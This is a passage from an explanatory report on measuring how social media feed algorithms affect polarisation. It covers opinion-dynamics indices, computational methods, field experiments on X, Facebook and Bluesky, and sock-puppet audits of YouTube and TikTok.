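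X and Y are estimates too, because only the platform knows what each timeline contained. For X, Zhou and colleagues sorted hashtags into 100 topics and assumed that each user's timeline covered the topics that user posted about. Somebody who reads mostly about football but posts only about elections would therefore appear to have a timeline full of elections. For Y, they used each account's share of the retweets on a topic. These data are good enough to test the method, but not to measure what the platform's own algorithm does to polarisation.

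### Changing the mix of topics

Zhou and colleagues then searched for the timelines that minimise P + D. They let each topic's share of a user's timeline change by up to ten percentage points and set C to 0.1. P + D fell by 6.6% in the larger X network and by 3.8% in the smaller one. In 21 other real networks with artificially generated opinions and topics, it fell by 5.7% to 14.4%.

Zhou and colleagues also tried two simpler strategies. Replacing controversial topics with uncontroversial ones lowered P + D by only 0.3% in both X networks. Giving users more of the topics dominated by people who disagree with them lowered it by 5.6% in the larger network, nearly as much as the full search. The full search also favoured one-sided topics, especially political ones, although it had no information about their content. When they didn't allow it to change political topics, the reduction shrank from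 6.6% to 2.3%. This is to be expected in a model where contact always draws opinions together.

An auditor would want to know how much of the 6.6% fall was in polarisation, but the study focuses on the sum, P + D. In the two-community model from the previous section, if P + D is a fraction x of the innate spread, then P is a fraction x², so a 6.6% fall in the sum would mean a fall of about 13% in P. The X network is less tidy than that model, so the real figure could be quite different.

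*Towards Consensus* gives another reason to compute P separately. P + D depends heavily on how many ties a network has, and in a dense network it consists mostly of disagreement. In the two-community model, D is 2b times P, where b is a user's total tie weight to the other side. If each user has ten ties of weight 1 to the other side, D is 20 times P, and an auditor can learn very little about polarisation from the sum.

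### Adding a feed to the four-user network

The four users from the first section can show what happens when a feed adds ties. Their follow graph is the mixed network, in which Ann and Dora each have ties of weight 1 to Ben and Carl. With four ties and four users, W = 4 and n = 4, so the factor CW/2n is 0.5 when C = 1. There are two topics. Ann and Ben, who form one camp, each write half of the posts on the first, and Carl and Dora, who form the other, each write half on the second.

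Suppose 95% of each user's feed comes from their own camp. Ann's row of X is then 0.95 and 0.05, and her row of XY is 0.475 for herself, 0.475 for Ben, and 0.025 each for Carl and Dora. Adding the transpose doubles these numbers and the factor of 0.5 halves them, so they are also the weights that the feed adds. Ann's tie to herself cancels out in the Laplacian, so it has no effect. Her total weight on the other camp, b, rises from 1 to 1.05.

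The earlier formulas then give the expressed opinions and both indices. If the feed is instead split 50/50 between the camps, it adds 0.25 each for Carl and Dora, and b is 1.5.

| | No feed | 95% own-camp feed | 50/50 feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the other camp, b | 1 | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| Expressed opinions | ±0.333 | ±0.323 | ±0.250 |
| Polarisation index, P | 0.444 | 0.416 | 0.250 |
| Disagreement index, D | 0.889 | 0.874 | 0.750 |
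| P + D | 1.333 | 1.290 | 1.000 |

Even the feed with one post in twenty from the other camp lowers both indices, because the model adds those posts to what users already hear from the people they follow, without replacing any of it.

### Adding ties can never raise P + D

This result isn't peculiar to the example. As the previous section noted, equilibrium opinions minimise D plus internal conflict. For an arbitrary set of opinions y, that quantity is

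E(y) = Σ wᵢⱼ(yᵢ − yⱼ)² + Σ (yᵢ − sᵢ)²

where the first sum runs over all ties and the second over all users. A new tie, or more weight on an old one, adds something positive or zero to the first sum and doesn't affect the second. E(y) therefore rises or stays the same for every possible y, which means that its minimum can't fall. By the conservation law, P + D is the innate spread minus this minimum, so it can't rise.

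The proof holds for any X who gains a tie to any Y. Bhalla and colleagues derived a formula for the size of the drop when that is a single tie of weight 1.

P alone can rise when a feed adds ties, as it did when Eva and Gus gained a link in the previous section. *Towards Consensus* shows that, for most pairs of users, extra weight between them would raise P under some set of innate opinions. In one of its examples, where the innate opinions are 0, 0.4 and 1, any extra weight on one particular tie raises P. But whether P rises depends on the network and the opinions, so a rise isn't a dependable sign of a harmful feed. Enough extra weight, spread widely enough, always lowers P, and P is lowest when everyone is tied to everyone else at the maximum weight.

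### Comparing feeds of equal weight

An audit should therefore only compare feeds that have the same total weight. In the example, the 95% own-camp feed should be compared with a network in which users listen to others just as much, but without the algorithm's sorting. Each user's total weight is 2 without the feed and 3 with it, if we count Ann's tie to herself. Scaling up the follow ties to reach a total of 3 gives 1.5 to the ally and 1.5 to the opponent. P is then 0.25, the same as under the 50/50 feed. The own-camp feed raises P by 66% relative to this equal-weight network, although it lowered P by 6% relative to no feed.

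The model in *Rebalancing Social Feed to Minimize Polarization and Disagreement* (Cinus, Gionis and Bonchi, 2023) lets a platform change how often users see each account they follow, but it adds no new ties and keeps each user's total weight on those accounts at 1. A user's innate opinion therefore always gets half the weight, and the accounts they follow share the other half. Influence runs only from an account to its followers.

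Zhou and colleagues object that it is unclear how a platform would put such weights into a timeline algorithm. That matters to a platform that wants to change its feed, but little to an auditor, who only has to measure the existing feed. For an audit, the bigger drawback is that Cinus and colleagues consider only accounts that users already follow, while many feeds also show posts from strangers. The XY method includes these posts. An auditor can count posts from everyone, calculate each author's share of each user's feed, and multiply all the shares by the same total weight.

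The resulting ties are usually lopsided, since Carl may take up more of Ann's feed than she does of his. Averaging the two directions makes the ties symmetric and preserves their total weight across the network, though not for each user. The auditor could instead keep the one-way ties and compute P and D directly from the equilibrium opinions, but the conservation law and the proof above would then no longer apply.

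The topic method can also meet the equal-weight requirement, at least for the network as a whole, if the auditor uses the same C for both feeds. Zhou and colleagues did this in their search for better timelines, so their 6.6% reduction doesn't come from adding weight. But the size of the difference between two feeds still depends on C. The next table gives P under the four users' own-camp feed, divided by P under each of two baselines.

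| C | Compared with no feed | Compared with the 50/50 feed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 10.56 |

As C grows, the own-camp feed looks better compared with no feed and worse compared with the 50/50 feed. In the right-hand column, C doesn't change the direction of the result, but the rise can be 6% or tenfold depending on C. An auditor can't tell from a platform's logs which is correct.

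### Computing the indices for millions of users

The indices are easy to work out by hand for four users, but calculating them exactly by matrix inversion takes time that grows with the cube of the number of users. The topic method also adds many ties. In the larger X network, it adds one between about a third of all pairs of users, or roughly 120 million on top of the existing 268,860.

Each of these ties runs through one of the 100 topics, so Zhou and colleagues can work with the 100 columns of X and the 100 columns of Yᵀ instead of listing the ties. Their algorithm solves a system of equations on the follow graph for each column, then combines the solutions using a 200 × 200 matrix. For a network of 56,739 users, this takes about 15 seconds, compared with almost four hours for the exact method. The largest network they tested, with 2.5 million users, takes about 11 minutes. The errors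 are negligible wherever they could compare the two methods. On the larger X network, 150 steps of the search for better timelines take 19 minutes, which is less time than a single step takes with exact opinions.

Once an auditor has a network of ties, other algorithms can handle even more users. *Efficient Algorithms for Relevant Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Opinion Dynamics Model* passes opinions along ties. Each user starts with an estimate of zero and a remainder equal to their innate opinion. For a user with d contacts, the algorithm splits the remainder into d + 1 equal parts, adding one to the user's estimate and one to each contact's remainder. It stops when all the remainders are small. A faster version overshoots slightly at each step. It took about five minutes on a machine with 40 GB of memory to process a network from the Chinese platform Sina Weibo with 58.7 million users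 and 261 million ties.

The accuracy tests cover six smaller networks, the largest with 4 million users. The faster version's errors were at most 0.2% for P and 0.4% for D. However, the algorithm guarantees the accuracy of each user's estimated opinion, not of the indices. Suppose that two equal camps have expressed opinions of 0.49 and 0.51 on a 0-to-1 scale. With errors of 1%, the estimates could be 0.4851 and 0.5151. The gap would be 1.5 times its true width, and P would be 2.25 times its true value. An auditor should check for this error when opinions are nearly unanimous, as they were at baseline in Chitra and Musco's networks.

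*Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model* presents an even faster method based on the random walks from the first section. It starts walks from a random sample of 10,000 users, rather than estimating everyone's opinion, and repeats this 1,000 times. A walk that reaches the path of an earlier one stops there and takes that path's result. The method took 32 seconds on a Twitter network with 41.7 million users and 1.2 billion ties.

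Nobody knows how accurate that result was, because the slower method used as a reference couldn't process the network. On five smaller networks, the errors were between 1% and 3% for P and between 4% and 14% for D. D is less accurate because the algorithm calculates it by subtracting one estimate from another, and the errors in those estimates can be large compared with the difference. If two feeds differ by 5% in D, an auditor couldn't rely on this method to tell which has the higher D.

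Sometimes an auditor may need only a few users' opinions. Feng, Li and Peng (2025), in *Sublinear-Time Algorithms for Diagonally Dominant Systems and Applications to the Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, estimate a single user's expressed opinion while reading only a small part of the network. The number of queries needed is proportional to

((W_max + 1) / ε²) log(1/ε)

where W_max is the largest total tie weight of any user and ε is the permitted error. The number of users on the platform doesn't appear in the formula. The estimate falls within the permitted error at least two times in three, and the auditor can improve those odds by repeating the calculation and taking the median.

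Feng and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on their algorithm's dependence on tie weight in the worst case. Their algorithm accepts ties of any weight, which an exposure graph requires, though the tests on Sina Weibo and Twitter used ties of weight 1. It can work by repeatedly sampling one of a user's contacts at random, in proportion to tie weight, so a platform could answer its queries without handing over the full network.

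### An audit procedure

Computing time is therefore no longer much of an obstacle, even for very large platforms. The main difficulties are in the choices and estimates that come before the calculation. An audit could go as follows:

1. Choose the issue and the population. The model has one opinion scale, so immigration and taxes need separate runs unless a single left–right score will do. Decide which users to include, what the baseline feed is and which index matters most, before seeing any results.

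2. Estimate the users' innate opinions, and use the same estimates for both feeds. Record how uncertain they are.

3. Build both exposure graphs. Assuming that the platform or the law provides access to timeline data, count whose posts each user saw under the audited feed, and whose they would have seen under the baseline feed. One way to find out is to run both rankings on the same pool of available posts. If only topic totals are available, use X and Y, and split topics on which the feed shows different authors to different camps. Leave out users' own posts, and give both graphs the same total weight.

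4. Compute the equilibrium opinions, P and D for each graph. Express both indices as shares of the innate spread. Make sure that the algorithm's error is much smaller than the difference between the feeds.

5. Vary C and the opinion estimates. Repeat the calculation for values of C from 0.1 to at least 1, always with the same value for both feeds, and for other sets of opinions that fit the data about equally well. If the audited feed has a higher P in some runs and a lower one in others, the audit has no clear result.

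6. Report the P of the audited feed divided by the P of the baseline feed, with the lowest and highest values from all the runs, and do the same for D. Stretching the opinion scale doesn't change these ratios, which makes them easier to compare across studies than the indices themselves. For the four users, the own-camp feed has 1.66 times the polarisation of the 50/50 feed at C = 1, with a range from 1.06 to 1.66 as C goes from 0.1 to 1.

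## The case for measuring users' attitudes in field experiments

An auditor who follows the procedure above has to estimate users' innate opinions and pick a value for C, the strength of the feed's influence. Researchers can avoid both steps by running a field experiment, in which they assign people at random to different feeds, let them use the platform as usual, and later ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in every other way, including their innate opinions. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the feed caused the difference.

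An experiment can also detect effects that the FJ model excludes. In the symmetric version of the model, no feed can move the average opinion, and an opponent's insult draws the reader towards the opponent. Experimenters assume neither, so they can find that a feed shifted its users to the right or made them dislike each other more.

Most of these experiments measure affective polarisation, which is dislike of the opposing political side rather than distance between opinions. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate from 0 to 100 how warmly they feel towards a party or its supporters. They often convert the results to standard deviations to compare different questions. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

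### No measurable effect on Facebook and Instagram

The largest early experiments came from a collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But their affective polarisation, issue polarisation and political knowledge didn't change significantly.

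Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the filter bubble theory more directly in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They studied the effect of showing Facebook users fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, in an experiment with 23,377 users. Such posts made up 53.7% of the control group's feeds and 36.2% of the treated group's. After up to three months, the two groups did not differ detectably on any of eight attitude measures, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity.

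Most of the replacement posts, however, came from sources with no clear leaning rather than from the other side, and treated users became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw. The experiment could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but could not rule out much smaller ones. Nyhan and colleagues also tested only the removal of like-minded content. They chose not to add any, partly for ethical reasons.

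### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Removing an algorithm may be a poor test of what it has already done. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, compare it to making long-time users of a language-learning app stop for a week. They would speak the language about as well as before, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing.

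In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) therefore tested both switching users from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one and the reverse. X let users choose between the two feeds in the summer of 2023, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, asked which feed each person already used, and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed both surveys, 3,759 had used the algorithmic feed before the study and 1,206 the chronological one.

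The table compares people who had to switch with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. Differences are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
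| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right column are. On an index that combines every question about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off changed the index by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The group that started on the algorithmic feed was three times the size of the other, so a shift of 0.12 back to the left would have been easy to detect.

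Neither switch had a detectable effect on party allegiance or affective polarisation. The algorithm did change people's views on several issues, so an auditor who measured only how warmly people felt towards the other party would have missed its effect.

To find out why the effect ran in only one direction, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithm also cut news outlets' share of posts from 26.7% to 11.3% and raised political activists' share from 21.5% to 27.3%. Participants who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. Those who switched away kept following the accounts they had found there, so they still saw those accounts' posts.

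This complicates using a chronological feed as a baseline. By the end of the experiment, people who had switched to the algorithm would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts, even on their chronological feeds, than people who had never switched. An audit that compares the two feeds for long-time users will therefore count some of the algorithm's influence as part of the baseline.

The one-way effect may have another explanation. Participants had chosen their original feeds themselves, and those on the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics, but they acknowledge that the groups might also differ in unmeasured ways, such as a desire for control, that could affect how people respond to a new feed. The shift also seems to have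 come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

X's algorithm changes many things about a feed at once. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) isolated one kind of content. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that reordered their algorithmic feed before they saw it. A language model scored each political post by how many of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes it expressed, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to working with the other party. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

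The study lasted ten days, and the extension left every feed unchanged for the first three. In an experiment with 727 participants, the extension then moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen treatment group, which reduced that group's exposure to such posts by 91%. In a parallel experiment with the other 529 participants, it showed the treatment group additional hostile posts that matched each user's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

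An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reports the two results separately. People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals are wide, so the true effects could be very small or about twice as large as the estimates. Chance is a less likely explanation because the effects point in opposite directions, as predicted.

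Participants also answered questions inside the feed while scrolling. Those who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness, and those who saw more reported more of both, but Piccardi and colleagues found no lasting effect on emotions in the survey afterwards. About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

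These results don't contradict Gauthier and colleagues' finding on affective polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues showed what happens when a feed contains more or less of one type of post, whereas Gauthier and colleagues compared two feeds that X offered. An auditor judging a particular feed needs a comparison like Gauthier and colleagues', but an experiment like Piccardi and colleagues' can help explain the result.

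### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the browser method to Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, and ran it for six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 users to a control group or to one of five rankers, three of which came from a competition among researchers:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
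- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same but also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones that defied common ideas about Democrats and Republicans.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both sides to find valuable.
- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum.

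Together, the rankers reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines thermometer ratings with how comfortable people would be having friends from the other party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with a long-term rise in the United States of about 0.6 points a year, so the narrowing would offset about two and a half years of increase.

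Stray and colleagues also describe their effect as similar to Piccardi and colleagues' two-point effect, but the measures differ. Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the gap between participants' warmth towards their own side and the other side narrowed partly because they felt less warmly towards their own, which may not be what people hoping for less polarisation have in mind.

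All five rankers had estimated effects in the same direction. Only *Add News* (0.044 standard deviations) and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* (0.042) had effects that were individually statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to show that these two worked better than the others. People's trust in others rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side and knowledge of the news didn't change significantly.

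Participants with altered feeds spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. They rated their experience of the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. A platform could therefore reduce hostility without necessarily reducing the time people spend on it, though they might enjoy it a little less.

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is less than a quarter of the smallest that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out, so the Meta experiments and this one don't conflict. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, gives a different explanation, that the Meta researchers tested other kinds of change. Showing people more posts from the other side might do little unless both sides can appreciate those posts. Both explanations could be correct.

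### Feeds that researchers built themselves

Other researchers have written the ranking algorithms themselves, so they know exactly what they are testing. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2026) reports an online experiment with 1,500 Americans that measured beliefs rather than warmth. According to the University of Copenhagen's account of the study, *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, 500 participants first voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 then stated their beliefs, read a feed of three posts and stated their beliefs again.

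Burton and colleagues compared five ranking rules. The rule that showed people posts approved by their own political side left them with the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, and people rated these feeds favourably. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured only clicks, but this experiment shows that ranking posts separately for left and right can also change beliefs, at least for the few minutes between reading three posts and answering a question.

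Their alternatives worked less consistently. Promoting posts that both liberals and conservatives approved of brought the two sides closer in some cases, but the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes the effects as highly dependent on the topic. This makes it hard for an auditor to reach a single verdict on a feed.

The management researcher William Brady and colleagues built three feeds for the social network Bluesky and had 2,000 users try them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that, compared with a chronological feed, an engagement-based one increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Users of the engagement-based feed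 came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they didn't post, like or share significantly differently.

### When everyone else stays on the old feed

In the field experiments, researchers changed individual participants' feeds, while almost everyone those participants followed kept the old one. The usual analysis of a randomised experiment assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, but this is rarely true on a social network. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and shared.

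The four-user network shows how much this can matter if people influence each other as the FJ model assumes. Switching everyone from the mixed feed to the sorted one raised Ann's expressed opinion by 0.5, from 0.333 to 0.833. If only Ann switches, she gives weight 1.9 to Ben and 0.1 to Carl, while the other three still give 1 to each of their contacts. Solving the four update rules together then gives expressed opinions of 0.613 for Ann and 0.453 for Ben.

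Ben's opinion has moved from 0.333 to 0.453 although his feed hasn't changed, because he hears from Ann. An experimenter who used Ben as the control would measure an effect of 0.613 − 0.453 = 0.16, less than a third of the effect when everyone switches.

On a platform with millions of users, a few thousand participants would barely affect the control group. But their own contacts would still be hearing both sides. If Ben and Carl had so many other contacts that Ann couldn't influence them, their opinions would stay at 1/3 and −1/3, and Ann's would be

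(1 + 1.9 × 1/3 − 0.1 × 1/3) / 3 = 0.533

The experiment would then show an increase of 0.2, which is two fifths of the full effect. A larger sample wouldn't help, because every additional participant would be in Ann's position.

Evidence from a real platform suggests that indirect effects can be larger than direct ones. In a US experiment described by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Facebook showed users a message that let them announce they had voted and see how many others had. This led to about 60,000 extra votes among people who saw the message and another 280,000 among their friends. Counting only direct effects would have missed more than four fifths of the extra votes.

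Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect spillover of this kind to make most experimental estimates too small, although they accept that some could be too large. They think Piccardi and colleagues' experiment may be less affected than the others because it directly changed what participants saw. When an experimenter only switches someone to another algorithm, the posts available to that algorithm still depend on what everyone else has seen and shared.

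Stray and colleagues accept that they can't measure these indirect effects, but argue that their results probably understate the full effect. They cite research in which less polarised people liked and shared less polarising posts, which would spread the benefit if a platform changed everyone's feed. They also expect journalists, politicians and other creators to adapt to whatever the new algorithm promotes. And the extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants kept seeing unaltered feeds on their phones.

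The point about phones is hard to dispute. The argument about sharing is weaker, because Brady and colleagues found no significant change in what participants posted or shared over eight weeks, and Piccardi and colleagues found none over one week. The indirect effects might still appear over a longer period or spread in another way. For example, Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm changed whom people followed, which would give the newly followed accounts a larger audience.

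An auditor could accept the argument and treat an experimental estimate as a minimum. The estimate could then show that a feed does harm, but not that it is harmless, since the effect on the whole network could be much larger even if the estimate is near zero. To estimate the full effect from individual results, the auditor would need a model of how opinions spread, which the experiment was supposed to make unnecessary.

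A better solution is to assign whole groups of connected users to the same feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend this method, called graph cluster randomisation, and note that platforms have used it for years to test their own products. Researchers can also use existing communities, as in one field experiment that used Reddit's separate forums. But groups in a large network are never fully separate, so some influence still passes between them.

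Group assignment also requires more participants, because people in the same group tend to give similar answers. The standard correction divides the number of participants by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation between answers within a group. With 5,000 people in 100 groups of 50 and a correlation of only 0.05, the experiment would be about as informative as one with 1,450 people assigned individually.

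### Sample size, duration and changing algorithms

Detecting small effects requires large samples. In a simple comparison of two equal groups, researchers need about 2,200 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, the size that Gauthier and colleagues found. For an effect of 0.027, they need about 43,000. Stray and colleagues needed fewer people because they surveyed participants before and after the change and pooled all five rankers, but they still couldn't tell the rankers apart. An auditor would struggle to use such an experiment to choose between two similar versions of an algorithm.

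Payments to participants are a fairly small part of the cost. Piccardi and colleagues paid $20 to each person who finished, or about $25,000 overall, and Gauthier and colleagues paid up to $10. Recruiting and keeping participants is harder. YouGov contacted 13,265 people to get the 4,965 participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study. In Stray and colleagues' study, 17,095 people installed the extension, but the final survey received only 3,739 responses. They found no sign that dropout rates differed between rankers.

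The experiments are also short compared with the years that people spend on a platform. Piccardi and colleagues altered participants' feeds for a week and gave the final survey the next day, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. They reply that a platform would apply such a ranking continuously, so the effect wouldn't need to outlast it. That is reasonable, but it assumes that people don't get used to the new feed. Stray and colleagues' results are more reassuring because their experiment lasted about six months, and they cite industry experience that users adjust to a new algorithm in about three.

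Longer experiments also give a platform more time to change its algorithm, which it can do even during a study and without telling the researchers. Gauthier and colleagues finished collecting data in September 2023 and published their results in February 2026. X has since replaced the ranking system they tested, so the shift of 0.12 standard deviations may not apply to the current one.

Gauthier and colleagues accept that their results are specific to one platform, its owner's preferences and the period studied. Their explanation for the one-way effect might still hold when the estimate no longer does, since any algorithm that recommends accounts could have lasting effects through the ones people decide to follow. Researchers can also control the algorithm by supplying it themselves, as Brady and colleagues did on Bluesky. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building open-source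 recommenders that Bluesky users will be able to choose for their feeds. This would allow much longer studies of a known algorithm. However, people who choose such a feed may differ from those who don't, and an auditor couldn't use the results to determine what X's or Facebook's algorithm does.

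## The case for auditing what users are shown

An auditor who can't observe opinions or run a long experiment can take the simpler option of recording and reporting what a feed shows its users. The audit procedure above already requires these records to build the exposure graph. The argument for stopping there is that every later step depends on something nobody can observe, such as users' innate opinions or the strength of the feed's influence, C.

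In the earlier four-user example, 5% of the posts in the own-camp feed came from the other camp, compared with 50% in the 50/50 feed. An exposure audit would report those two percentages. The FJ audit converted them into a rise in polarisation of between 6% and more than tenfold, depending on C. With two symmetrical camps and equal total weight, a smaller share of posts from the other side always means a higher P, so both audits would rank any set of feeds in the same order. The FJ audit also estimates how much polarisation differs between feeds, but that estimate depends on a guess about C. The model is more useful in less regular networks, where it can trace how one user's feed affects people who never see it.

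Exposure audits can also detect a feed that favours one party, because counting the posts would reveal the imbalance straight away. The average opinion in the symmetric FJ model can't reveal it.

### 100,000 automated YouTube viewers

Many exposure audits use sock puppets, automated accounts that record what a platform recommends to a given kind of user. Real viewing histories mix the algorithm's choices with the viewer's own, since somebody who watches increasingly extreme videos may have gone looking for them. Auditors decide everything a sock puppet does, so they can separate the algorithm's choices from the viewer's.

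*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 sock puppets. Each one watched 100 videos for 30 seconds each, all from one of five political categories ranging from very left to very right. It then recorded the recommendations on its YouTube homepage and followed a chain of "up next" videos, as autoplay would.

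To place a video on the political scale, Haroon and colleagues found the Twitter users who had mentioned it and counted the well-known right-wing (R) and left-wing (L) accounts they followed. The video's slant is (R − L)/(R + L). If R is 30 and L is 10, the slant is 0.5, which they classed as "right" rather than "very right". An exposure audit therefore also involves some inference, but the inference is about videos, which other researchers can watch and classify themselves.

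The first video on the homepage was very left for 58% of the very-left sock puppets and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. Across the first eight videos, the figures fell to 33.6% and 48%. Sock puppets trained on centrist videos had a 30% chance of getting a centrist video first and a 44% chance of getting a right or very-right one first.

Further along the chains, the videos became only slightly more extreme. The share from channels that researchers had classed as problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories, grew but never exceeded 2.5%. Even so, 36% of the sock puppets, and up to 40% of the very-right ones, were recommended at least one such video. If 2.5% of recommendations are problematic, someone who gets 20 independent recommendations has a 40% chance of seeing at least one problematic video. YouTube could quote the share of recommendations while its critics quoted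 the share of viewers, so an exposure auditor also has to choose a measure before seeing the results.

The 40% figure also comes from sock puppet accounts, not YouTube's actual audience. To estimate how many people see such videos, an auditor would need to know how many real users watch videos the way the very-right accounts did. The audit is from 2023, so it can't show what YouTube recommends today.

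### Politics, vaccines and cooking on TikTok

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used only 68 sock puppets but made them behave more like people. A language model read each video's description and a transcript of its soundtrack, then decided whether the account should be interested. If so, the account watched the whole video, liked it and bookmarked it; otherwise, it moved on after a second or two. On 350 videos the researchers labelled by hand, the model identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time and the stance at least 90% of the time.

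In September 2025, 32 of the accounts searched for and watched 25 videos on one side of an issue. A day later, they began spending up to an hour a day on TikTok's For You feed, for 15 days. They also watched and liked any cooking videos they came across, as a neutral comparison. The table shows how many videos on its own issue each group of eight accounts then encountered.

| Issue | Videos on that issue |
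|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat-earth theory | 735 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

The politics accounts each saw about 43 political videos a day, and cooking videos stayed at around a quarter of their feeds. Cooking videos eventually dominated the other accounts' feeds. This happened faster for another 32 accounts that had started with equal numbers of cooking videos and videos on a polarising issue.

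Pecher and colleagues conclude that TikTok neutralises topics associated with misinformation. They argue that popularity can't fully explain the pattern, because hashtags about vaccines are roughly as popular as those about US politics. But the accounts liked every cooking video they saw, and each like signalled to TikTok's recommender to show more cooking. Accounts that saw only a handful of climate videos had almost no chance to signal interest in climate. The difference between politics and the other issues is large, but this design can't show whether TikTok suppresses those issues deliberately.

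They also checked whether feeds became more one-sided over the 15 days. TikTok continued to show accounts that had started on one side of US politics mostly content from that side, but the balance didn't change.

In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues ran four more accounts that watched both sides of US politics equally. Over nine days, these accounts' feeds went from roughly 85% left-leaning videos to 90%, or from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning). They note that political events at the time may have contributed. Four accounts are also too few to generalise about TikTok.

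*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier audit, pointed in the other direction. It reports 323 sock-puppet experiments, and according to PsyPost, TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos in that period. The two audits don't necessarily conflict, because they used different methods and the mix of videos on TikTok may have changed. Findings about a feed can go out of date quickly, but an auditor can rerun a sock-puppet test in a couple of weeks without recruiting thousands of people.

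### What X promotes to real users

New automated accounts have no friends or history on the platform, and TikTok may treat them differently from ordinary users. Auditors can avoid this problem by recording real people's feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of this kind, conducted with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that the algorithm would have shown each person. As a chronological baseline, the researchers also retrieved the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed.

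Participants then answered questions about all the posts in random order. The algorithm's selection contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents than the chronological one, and participants said it made them feel worse about the other side. They didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm picked.

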